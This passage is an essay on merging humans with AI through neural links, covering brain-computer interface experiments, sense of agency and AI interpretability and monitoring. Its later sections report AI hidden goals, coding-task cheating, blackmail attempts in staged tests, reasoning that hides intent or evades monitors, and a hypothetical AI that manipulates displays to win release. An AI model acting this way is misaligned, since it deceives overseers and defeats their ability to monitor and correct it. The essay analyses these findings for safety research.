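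This result bears on Musk's call for a faster connection. In these conversations, a slower connection put the human and the machine on equal terms. A faster one would let more claims through, and nothing in the experiment suggests that people would get better at checking them. A defender of Musk's proposal could answer that the subjects were strangers reading text on a screen, with no quick way to check anything, and that a good neural link would also speed up a person's skepticism. That might be true, but any design would have to improve the person's checking at least as much as it increased the flow of claims.

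Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the same people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about a single 15-minute conversation. But someone joined to an AI would be in conversation with it all day, and no one has tested whether the effects would then add up or people would become resistant.

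### Closer links and other goals

In the writing and persuasion experiments, the researchers chose what the AI should argue for. The results therefore show how much an AI can influence people, but not that any AI would do so for its own purposes. In the medical trials and most of the experiments on decisions, the AI's only purpose was to get the answer right.

An AI can also steer people without a hidden plan. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that people's opinions shifted in spoken conversations with an AI even when it was not arguing for a particular direction. In *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to improve human thinking, Erler and Müller warn that a firm could deliberately build an AI adviser to nudge users toward choices that suit the firm or its business partners. They recommend that users apply critical judgment, that independent bodies certify such advisers, and that the advisers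 justify each recommendation in detail. Certification looks the most promising because it does not depend on users noticing the nudges as they happen.

Defenders of merging can also use this evidence to support their view. If pairs do badly because people are poor at deciding when to trust a separate adviser, the remedy may be to stop having a separate adviser. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) accepts that human-AI teams tend to fall short in tasks that require judgment, but argues that lasting gains will come when the AI works as an internal part of a person's thinking. Tong works for a company, and his paper is a review that doesn't test the idea, but the idea is reasonable. The brain combines input from both eyes very well without the person consciously deciding which eye to trust.

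Something would still have to determine how much weight each part gets, as the factor a does in the formula for shared control. If the pair always used the AI's answer, it would gain 4 percentage points on the hotel reviews and lose 17 on the birds. A rule that favored whichever part was more reliable on each question could probably do better than either part alone, if someone could measure that reliability. The researchers could measure it in these experiments because they already knew which reviews were fake.

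Ruth has no such answer key. The planner's recommendation of a separate list reliably shortens the main list but does not reliably get patients treated. A rule that judged the planner by list length would therefore give its advice increasing weight. Ruth's clumsy habit of overruling the planner makes her less accurate while their goals match. But if their goals differ, that habit is all that protects her patients, and a merger that removed it to improve the pair's score would leave them unprotected.

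## Experiments with brain implants that share control

Some brain-computer interfaces already share control between person and machine, without the person deciding each time how far to trust the machine. Engineers build them mostly for people with paralysis, and the machine does a modest part of the work, such as closing a robot hand around a cup. But the commands come from the brain, so these devices are closer to a merger than a chatbot is. Researchers can also use them to study whether people know which actions are their own.

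### From a brain signal to an action

Suppose a man with paralyzed legs wants to move a cursor to a button on the right of a screen. A device with an AI assistant could help him in four steps.

1. He tries to move his right leg, which changes the electrical activity of his brain. A program trained on his earlier attempts decodes the new activity as "right."
2. The signal is noisy, so the program often gets the direction wrong. But the screen has only a few buttons, and the assistant uses their positions and the cursor's recent path to infer which one he wants.
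3. The device blends the decoded direction with the assistant's estimate, as in the formula for shared control.
4. The cursor moves, he sees where it went, and he adjusts. If he is controlling a robot arm, the machine may carry out the final grasp by itself.

The assistant can help only if it can work out the possible goals. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives free drawing as an example with no such goals, where the device must rely on the decoded signal alone.

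Decoding can fail in a way that resembles the coin problem in AI training. People look where they want a cursor to go, and eye movements affect the recording, so a program could learn to follow the eyes instead of the attempted leg movement. Lee and colleagues trained their program on a task that separated the two. For example, the words "left leg" might appear at the upper right of the screen, so looking toward them gave no clue to the correct answer. After training, the researchers could not recover the position of the words from the program's internal activity better than chance.

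### The UCLA copilots

The same team, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published its results in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). The four participants wore electrode caps instead of having implants. A cap is much safer than surgery but picks up a much weaker signal. Three participants had no impairment, and the fourth was paralyzed from the waist down.

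In one task, a paralyzed man and three other participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. Without an AI copilot, the paralyzed man typically hit 88% of the targets and took about 10 seconds for each. With the copilot, his rate of hitting targets was 3.9 times higher, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. The other three roughly doubled their rate, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

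The other task was to move four blocks to four marked places with a robot arm. The paralyzed man could not do this alone. With the copilot he needed about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). This very simple copilot used a camera to locate the blocks and the marked places, and it picked up a block whenever the robot hand came within an inch of it. The man chose a block by steering the hand toward it, and the copilot decided when and how to grasp it.

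The team also ran an easier version with a single block and a single target. The participants succeeded this often:

| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant A | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant B | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant C | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Even with help, the paralyzed man failed at this version more than two-thirds of the time. Yet the review reports a 93% success rate for him on the four-block task. He probably did better there because he could correct his mistakes. A single-block attempt ended after 40 seconds of movement or as soon as he put the block down anywhere, but in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

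In four of the participant's seven attempts at the longer task, the copilot also used the direction of his decoded movement to guess which block or place he wanted. With this rule, the arm once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put one down at a place it had reached. Three errors are weak evidence, but they occurred when the copilot was doing more of the guessing. Unlike a misplaced block, a wrong guess about a payment or a message may be impossible to undo.

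The study provides little evidence of how many people could use such a system. Two other paralyzed people took part for one day, but the cap did not pick up usable signals from their attempted leg movements.

People with implants have shared control in a similar way. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a robot arm that two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) operated through electrodes in their brains. A computer inferred which object the user wanted and helped the arm handle it. Once the robot hand held an object, it kept squeezing until the user's signal to let go passed a preset strength. This is sensible, because a moment's noise in the signal could otherwise make the hand drop a glass, but it also means that engineers decided in advance how strong a person's signal must be before the machine acts on it.

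### Grok and the Neuralink implant

In the autumn of 2026, Neuralink connected an implant to Grok, an AI agent from Musk's company xAI that carries out computer tasks by itself. The user has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles, and can no longer speak or move unaided. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), he silently says "Hey Neuralink" and states a task, and Grok takes over the operating system to do it. Engineers tested the prototype during a 72-hour session at his home. According to GSMinfo's *Neuralink дозволила людині розмовляти телефоном силою думки*, the implant picks up signals that occur when he tries to form particular words. It does not read whatever he happens to be thinking.

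Suppose he asks Grok to order a pizza. He has decided that he wants one and how to ask for it. The decoder detects that he is trying to speak and works out which words he means. Grok would have to settle everything else, including which restaurant to use, what to do if his usual pizza has sold out, and when the job is finished. The man in the UCLA study steered the arm most of the way and could see a mistake developing. Here, the user's part may end after one sentence, and it is unclear whether he can approve or stop individual steps. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink has not published detailed figures on the connection's speed, accuracy or reliability, and only one participant has tried it.

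Decoding errors would also leave more decisions to the agent. Neuralink says that a participant in its speech trial reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%. If that is the share of words the decoder gets wrong, and the errors are independent, about 45% of ten-word instructions would contain at least one wrong word. Grok could often guess the intended word from the context, but then it would be deciding what the user had asked for.

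Another design lets the user check the implant's output. Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, uses an implant that turns his attempts to speak into words on a screen and then into a synthetic version of his old voice. He can rate the accuracy of each statement and correct it by moving a cursor, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Checking takes time, so this design gives up some of the speed that Musk wants.

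Bradford Smith, an earlier Neuralink user who cannot speak, chose to communicate faster with AI help. He had typed slowly with a device that tracked his eyes. After he received his implant, Grok suggested things for him to say and drafted some of the replies he posted online in 2025, t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports. In one reply he described himself as "typing this straight from my brain". Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* noted that it contained several long dashes, which chatbots often use. The dashes don't prove that Grok wrote the reply, but they show how hard it is for a reader to tell. Smith may also find it hard to say exactly how much of such a reply is his, just as most people who wrote with an opinionated assistant denied that it had affected their argument. He may still reasonably prefer replying quickly with Grok's help to writing every word slowly himself.

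### When people feel in control

The sense of agency is the feeling that one is causing an action. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, describe it as arising when the sensations a person expects from an intended movement match the ones that follow. If I reach for a cup and see my hand reach for it, I feel that I did it. On this account, the feeling depends on how well the result fits the intention, regardless of what produced it.

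Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, tested this with a man with tetraplegia who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. A computer decoded which of four hand movements he was attempting, and a device on his forearm stimulated his muscles to produce it. In half the trials, the researchers made the system do the opposite, so that his hand closed when he tried to open it. A screen hid his real hand and showed him a virtual one, whose movement the researchers could also reverse. After each of 844 trials, they asked whether he felt in control.

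He gave these answers when he could both see and feel a movement:

| Movement he saw | Movement he felt | Said he was in control |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
| Opposite | As intended | 69% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

This is good evidence that a person can notice when an implant does the reverse of what they intended. If the trials were independent, the participant would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of accepting three fully reversed movements in a row. But when only the movement he felt was wrong, he still claimed control slightly more than half the time, so a misleading display could apparently hide some of what the device was doing to his hand.

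More worryingly, the recordings showed that activity in the man's motor cortex reflected his intended movement before the hand moved, but shortly after the muscle stimulation began, it looked more like the movement the device had produced. When that was the opposite movement, the decoder found less evidence of his original intention and more of the opposite one. A merged AI that took its instructions from this part of the brain could cause an action and then read it back as the person's own choice. The same might not happen with Ruth's approval of a plan, because motor cortex records movements rather than considered wishes. But a designer who wanted to read approval from the brain would have to rule out this effect.

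All of this evidence comes from one man, who had already used his implant for two years. Serino and colleagues warn that he may have been unusually skilled and that his injury may have changed his brain. A later study from an overlapping team, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, used a similar procedure but also had only one implanted participant.

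People seem much worse at noticing interference that helps them. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that a mismatch between brain signals and results normally weakens the sense of agency, but not when it corrects an action the person is controlling badly. *Mine Works Better*, a study of brain interfaces in virtual reality, reviews several experiments with sham feedback, which makes people think they have succeeded regardless of their brain signals. In one, people felt in control when they had no control at all. In another, participants controlled a robot body that responded correctly 80% of the time and rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added enough sham successes to bring the rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6.

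Flattering feedback also helped people who had been controlling the interface badly to improve, but those who had been doing well got worse. An assistant that quietly fixes its user's errors could therefore make a skilled user worse without the user noticing.

In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, 21 participants felt more agency over a robotic hand when it did what their brain signals indicated than when it did something else. Their ratings for sham feedback fell in between. The difference between real and sham feedback could have been due to chance, though a larger experiment might have found a reliable difference.

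### Urges and movements caused by stimulation

In these experiments, the person already had an intention, and the researchers altered what happened next. An implant with write access might instead change the intention.

In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported the effects of applying electric current to the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* recounts that stimulating the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, produced "an urge to move". With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved when they had not. Stimulating an area farther forward made patients move without realizing it.

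This is fairly direct evidence that electrical current can separate the feeling of intending a movement from the movement itself. But the finding about urges comes from only four patients, and one of them had a tumor near the stimulated spot that might have reorganized the surrounding brain. The 2009 patients also had a reason to expect something odd, since surgeons were operating on their brains. *Illusory Sensation of Movement* used magnetic pulses through the scalp instead and found that stimulating the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. It stimulated a different spot for a much shorter time and tested for a sensation of movement, not an urge to move, so its result doesn't refute Desmurget's.

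An older case is more striking but much weaker as evidence. In his 1969 book *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado described a patient who turned his head and looked around when Delgado stimulated his brain. Asked what he was doing, the patient gave ordinary reasons, such as that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. He may have invented these reasons for a movement that Delgado had caused, but Delgado could not exclude the possibility that the current had produced a hallucination, which could have given the patient a reason to look around. An anecdote about one patient isn't enough to decide between these explanations, and asking people what they are doing encourages them to find a reason.

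### Whether Ruth would notice

Whether a person would notice being steered through an implant depends on how the steering works. If Ruth meant to keep a patient on the surgical list and her implant made her hand press "remove", she would almost certainly realize that something was wrong. An AI could not control her for long by repeatedly reversing her actions.

Suppose instead that she silently tells her planner to get the surgical list below 200 patients by Friday. The planner moves 40 people who need scans to a separate list, and by Friday the surgical list is down to 185. She intended the list to shrink and it did, so she feels responsible for the result, and to some extent she is. But feeling responsible wouldn't help her notice what happened to the 40 patients. This seems to me the most realistic danger, because the planner doesn't have to write anything to her brain.

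A planner that could make Ruth want to use a separate list would be even harder to notice, because that wish would not conflict with anything she already intended. There is little evidence that a planner could do this. An urge to move a hand is far simpler than a wish to reorganize a hospital, and nobody has shown that stimulation can implant a chosen plan. Some patients' wishes have changed during long-term brain stimulation, but that does not show that anyone could choose the new wish in advance.

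Ruth would not have to rely on her feelings alone. Her colleagues might ask where the 40 patients had gone, and the hospital could keep a record of every signal the implant sent or received. Both safeguards work only if other people keep treating the planner as separate from Ruth.

### Stated goals and off switches

Defenders of these devices can reply that neither experiment gave the machine a goal that competed with its user's. The UCLA copilot moved blocks that a man was trying to move, and Grok acts when its user gives it a task. If either machine misbehaves, someone can switch it off. The help also gives these people more control over their lives, even if they have less control over each movement. Before he had the copilot, the man in the UCLA study had full control of the arm but could not move a single block with it.

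I think this reply is right about present devices, and it would be a mistake to treat paralyzed people as victims of their own equipment. But it is much less reassuring about merging with a more capable AI. Ruth also stated her goal, and the trouble came from how the planner achieved it. An instruction to an agent leaves out far more than an instruction to a robot arm that can only pick up and put down blocks.

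Even a person who sees a reason to switch off an implant may depend on it too much to do so. Smith calls his implant his primary means of communication, so without it he would lose much of his ability to talk to other people. He might also need somebody else to turn it off. Neuralink's speech users previously had to press a physical button to start and stop the decoding, according to DonanımHaber's *İnsan beyni yapay zekaya bağlandı*, but the newer system detects when they are trying to speak. This is a clear improvement for someone who will soon lose the muscle control needed to press a button, but it also means that a program now determines when he has started and finished giving an instruction.

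## Whether a neural link would show a person the AI's true goals

So far, Ruth's link has mostly carried information about her to the planner. A two-way link would also carry information back, and defenders of merging can hope that it would show her the planner's true goals. She could follow its reasoning as it happened, as in the design where she approves or rejects that reasoning, and stop the trick with the lists before the planner moved any patients.

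The numbered argument does not rule out this hope, because the link would show Ruth the planner's goals even though it would not improve them. Few people have developed the idea. In January 2023, 16 researchers held a two-hour workshop on how devices that read or alter the brain might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists the six kinds of approach they came up with, including enhancing human researchers, emulating whole brains and using brain recordings to reward an AI. None of the six is a link for showing someone an AI's goals, although the organizers thought they had probably missed some possibilities.

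For Ruth to see the planner's goal, four things have to happen:

1. The planner's internal activity has to represent the goal in some form.
2. Somebody has to find that representation.
3. A device has to translate it into activity that Ruth's brain can use.
4. Ruth has to understand it, and recognize it as the planner's goal and not an idea of her own.

Researchers have some evidence about each step, but none of it comes from a person linked to an AI.

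### Finding a goal inside an AI model

Hidden goals can leave traces that people can find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately gave a language model a hidden goal. They trained it to cater to the supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. One such quirk was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They also trained the model to keep this goal secret. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three that could inspect the model's internal activity and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. The extra access clearly helped, but because the successful teams had both kinds, the result doesn't show that inspecting internal activity alone would have been enough.

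Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a more direct way of reading a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers before it produces a word. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer alters the last layer, and averages this effect over a thousand sample texts. It then applies the step that the model normally uses to turn numbers into words:

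word scores = final step (J × activity at the layer)

Here J is the averaged effect. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, even if it never says them. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the readout, although neither the question nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so it was evidently using the pattern to work out the answer.

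Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model with the planted goal. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared as it began its answers, even when the request was only to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared in a comparable model without the goal. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared as it began answering ordinary coding requests. According to Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the paper's findings on another model.

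This is good evidence that a link could show Ruth signs of her planner's true goals. But the researchers knew which words to count because they knew what the planted goals were. They also had to look at the right moment, since the cheating model showed no sign of its habit on requests unrelated to code. Nobody knows in advance which words would reveal the planner's goals, or when they would appear.

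Much of what a model does also bypasses the readable part, which accounts for less than a tenth of its internal activity. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the readable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then chose Victor Hugo when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Continuing a text is such a practiced skill that it didn't depend on the readable pattern. A planner that had moved patients to a separate list thousands of times might do that automatically too, and Ruth would see nothing about it. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility, which is one reason they don't claim their method is enough to monitor a model for misalignment.

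Even a clear readout can mislead. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before Claude had written anything, a readout of its active concepts included "leverage", "threat" and "murder". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, though a person who saw those words might have expected it to. A list of active concepts doesn't show how they relate, so "leverage" could be part of a plan or part of a reason for rejecting one.

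The readout also included "fake" and "fictional." When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words like these, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing that the situation was staged. What Ruth saw of her planner during a trial period might therefore be a poor guide to what it would do when running a real hospital.

False alarms would also be a practical problem. Suppose 1% of the planner's plans contain a trick, and an alarm based on its internal activity catches 90% of the tricks but also goes off for 5% of the honest plans. Out of 1,000 plans, it would flag 9 tricks and about 50 honest plans. Ruth could probably investigate 59 surgery plans over a year, but she could not keep up if the planner made 1,000 choices a second and the alarm flagged about 59 of them every second.

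She could also ask the planner what it wants, but even an honest planner might not know. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the pattern for a concept into a Claude model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never falsely claimed to notice one in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, the concept was "ocean", and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

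In another of these experiments, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it did not belong. The model normally described the word as an accident, but if Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it described the word as intended. The more capable models generally did better in these experiments, and newer ones may be better still. But detecting a single planted concept is much simpler than accurately describing one's own goals.

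### Reasoning that people can already read

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Reading this text, called a chain of thought, is the closest anyone has come to following an AI's thinking as it happens. It often works well. For example, models that were about to cheat on a task have written "Let's hack", according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that watching the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says.

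A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment with other models and hints and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which was within the range Chen's team had found for different kinds of hint. The rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of hint.

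In every model family that *Lie to Me* tested, the models mentioned hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Ruth's approval is a kind of social pressure, so a planner that chose a plan to please her might be less likely to write that down than one that had broken into a file. But the models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and then left it out of the answer, so someone who could see the reasoning would still learn more than someone who saw only the plan. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calls the earlier estimate of this gap approximate because it relied on matching keywords.

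In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating (*Safety overview*, 2026). It escaped the company's monitors in some tests, mostly ones in which OpenAI had told it to try. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. The difficulty of monitoring it is still worrying, because a good record is easier to trust when someone can check the reasoning behind it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

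*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though OpenAI says it did not intend this. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers trace the loss of transparency partly to efforts to save computing power, and partly to how the models are designed and trained. The researchers had found earlier that a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. Musk wants a faster connection between people and AI, but reasoning that people can read tends to be slow.

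Some critics expect AI reasoning to become harder to read. OpenAI's Astra runs its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more work before it writes anything. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would take this further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Greg Bensinger, Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment."

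Researchers can already read a model's activity directly on an ordinary computer, with tools such as the Jacobian lens. A neural link would only change how the results are delivered. This applies even if models stop thinking in words, which a defender of merging could argue would make a link necessary.

### Getting the goal into Ruth's brain

Even if researchers found the pattern in the planner that stands for shortening the list, a device would still have to produce activity in Ruth's brain that means the same thing to her. The nearest experiments connect one person's brain to another's, and the best known have sent very little information. In 2014 Rajesh Rao, Andrea Stocco and colleagues recorded brain activity from one person imagining a hand movement and used a magnetic pulse to make another person's hand move, which fired a cannon in a video game. The pulse did not convey the first person's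 reason for the movement.

In the same year, Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. They coded the letters as bits and used magnetic pulses to make the receivers see flashes of light for some bits and not others. The receivers got about two bits a minute. At five bits for each letter or space, the message "shorten the list" would take about 40 minutes.

A 2019 experiment called BrainNet linked three people at a time. Two could see the whole screen of a game like Tetris, and each sent a yes or no about whether to rotate a block. The third had to decide without seeing where the block would land. Five groups made the right choice about 81% of the time. When the researchers deliberately garbled one sender's signals, the receivers learned to rely on the other sender. This is encouraging, but the receivers could find out whether each choice had been right,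 whereas Ruth can't learn the planner's aims from seeing her list get shorter.

Surgical implants could carry much more information than these devices, which all worked from outside the skull. A far richer link also occurs naturally in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. According to their family and doctors, each can sense some of what the other sees, feels and tastes. Tatiana, who doesn't like ketchup, once tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. The twins also say they can talk to each other silently.

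Researchers have published few controlled tests of the twins, but the twins' case suggests that a link can make someone else's experience directly available. It also suggests that two people can be very closely linked and still have separate wishes, since Tatiana tasted the ketchup without coming to like it. The twins also have two human brains that have been connected since before birth, whereas the planner's activity is a set of numbers that has no natural counterpart in Ruth's brain.

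So the link would need a translator, probably another AI model, and Ruth would then depend on the translator as well as the planner. The Jacobian lens is fairly easy to trust because it is a fixed calculation, but it can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues note that other methods can describe a model's activity in whole sentences, but these methods take more resources and their descriptions are more likely to include invented details. A link that gave Ruth complete thoughts would be more like those methods.

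If the developers trained the translator by rewarding it whenever Ruth found its output clear and convincing, they would repeat the mistake they made with the planner. Training it on models with planted goals seems much better, because the developers would know the right answers. But a translator that reports planted goals correctly might still fail on a goal that arose by accident and that nobody has thought to look for.

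### Sharing a brain with a process

Even if the AI is "you", as in Musk's version of merging, you might still need the translator to know what it wants. You may know what you want yourself, but people are often wrong about why they do things, and no implant is likely to match the connections between the parts of a healthy brain.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

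People can also defend a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once only 13% of the time. Many who missed it explained the choice without difficulty, and some praised features that only the wrong face had.

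Patients who have had the main connection between their brain hemispheres cut to treat severe epilepsy provide a more dramatic example. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. Asked to pick related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere had to explain the choice without having seen the snow, and he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

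People do know some of their own reasons. Someone who goes to the kitchen for a glass of water can usually say why. The choices of stockings and faces were trivial, and the split-brain patient might have given the right explanation if the connection had been intact. But these people did not feel that they were guessing. An urge produced by electrical stimulation can also feel like one's own. If the planner's preference for a separate list reached Ruth as a feeling that the separate list was a good idea, she would probably find a reason for it. She might say, and believe, that patients who still need a scan aren't really waiting for surgery yet.

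Ruth would therefore do better if the planner's goals were labeled with their source. That is possible, but the label would make the planner feel like somebody else again, which Musk's version of merging was supposed to avoid.

### Learning what a machine knows

Even a correctly labeled goal wouldn't help Ruth if she couldn't understand it. niplav expects this to become a problem as AI systems surpass people, because the systems may use increasingly alien abstractions that somebody has to translate into human concepts. niplav also thinks that combinations of people and AI might then lose out to AI working alone.

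The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that human games did not seem to contain. They kept only those they could teach to a weaker program, then gave four top grandmasters puzzles that illustrated each concept. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

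Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, this is a real success, and the grandmasters learned from examples, without a neural link or even names for the concepts. A link might speed up that kind of teaching or give people a feel for ideas that are hard to put into words.

The experiment was easier than Ruth's situation in two ways. First, Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on another program and left out those that were hardest to teach. A similar test might remove a planner's most important concepts. Second, everybody already knew that AlphaZero's goal was to win, so the grandmasters could study its moves without questioning their purpose. Ruth could learn a great deal about scheduling from her planner without finding out whether it was using that knowledge for her patients.

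### When the AI can influence the display

All of this assumes that the planner does not affect what Ruth sees. niplav points out that an AI that knew enough about human psychology and the tools people used to inspect it might make those tools show something manipulative. For instance, it might appear to be suffering because people had not given it free access to the world, and Ruth might let it out because she felt sorry for it. The AI would not need write access in the usual sense to do this, since people can also be moved by what they see on a screen. A neural link could make the danger worse, because Ruth would have less opportunity to step back from something she felt directly than from something she read.

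No one has shown that a present-day AI does this on its own initiative. But training can also make a display unreliable without any plan on the AI's part. In work published in March 2025, OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Most of the cheating continued, and the model learned to hide its intentions. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative.

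That advice would be hard to follow in a coupled system. If Ruth recoils whenever she senses that the planner is about to use the separate list, and the planner learns from her reactions, she penalizes the thought as well as the action. After a year, she might sense nothing objectionable in its thinking and be unable to tell whether it had stopped using such tricks or their traces no longer reached her.

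Developers could prevent this by letting Ruth observe the planner without letting it learn from her reactions. They could also give the job to somebody else, who would study recordings of the planner's activity and never take part in its decisions. niplav's case for brain interfaces is strongest here. An overseer with a fast link and a sharper mind could review more recordings, notice odd patterns earlier and perhaps improve the tools for reading them. But that overseer would have to stay separate from the planner, as the teams that found the planted goal were separate from the model they studied.

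## Studies of whether intelligence or power makes people safer

An overseer with a fast link to an AI and a sharper mind would still be a person, and might misuse both their intelligence and their authority. There are no amplified humans to study yet, but economists and psychologists have compared more and less intelligent people, and have studied how ordinary people behave when they gain power over others.

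### Intelligence and cooperation

The most encouraging evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. For Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, students in Britain played it for money. A player earned this many points per round:

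| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting always earned more points. But after each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a pair could expect three more rounds. A player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 2 points, then lost 23 in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating.

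Proto and colleagues tested 792 students in this and similar games. In most sessions, they separated students into high and low scorers on a reasoning test, without telling them how they had chosen the groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, both groups cooperated at about the same rate at first. The high scorers eventually cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, while the low scorers stayed at about 40%.

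The high scorers don't seem to have been nicer. When the researchers asked the students about their motives, the two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right. But the low scorers more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues think the low scorers lost track of a good plan when they saw a quick gain.

The high scorers' advantage also largely disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50%. Apart from one unusual session, both groups then cooperated little. If a partner will either always defect or cooperate until the other player defects, and the chance of another round is 75%, cooperating earns more on average than defecting when the partner is more than about 16% likely to be the cooperative kind. That threshold rises to about 38% when the chance of another round is 50%.

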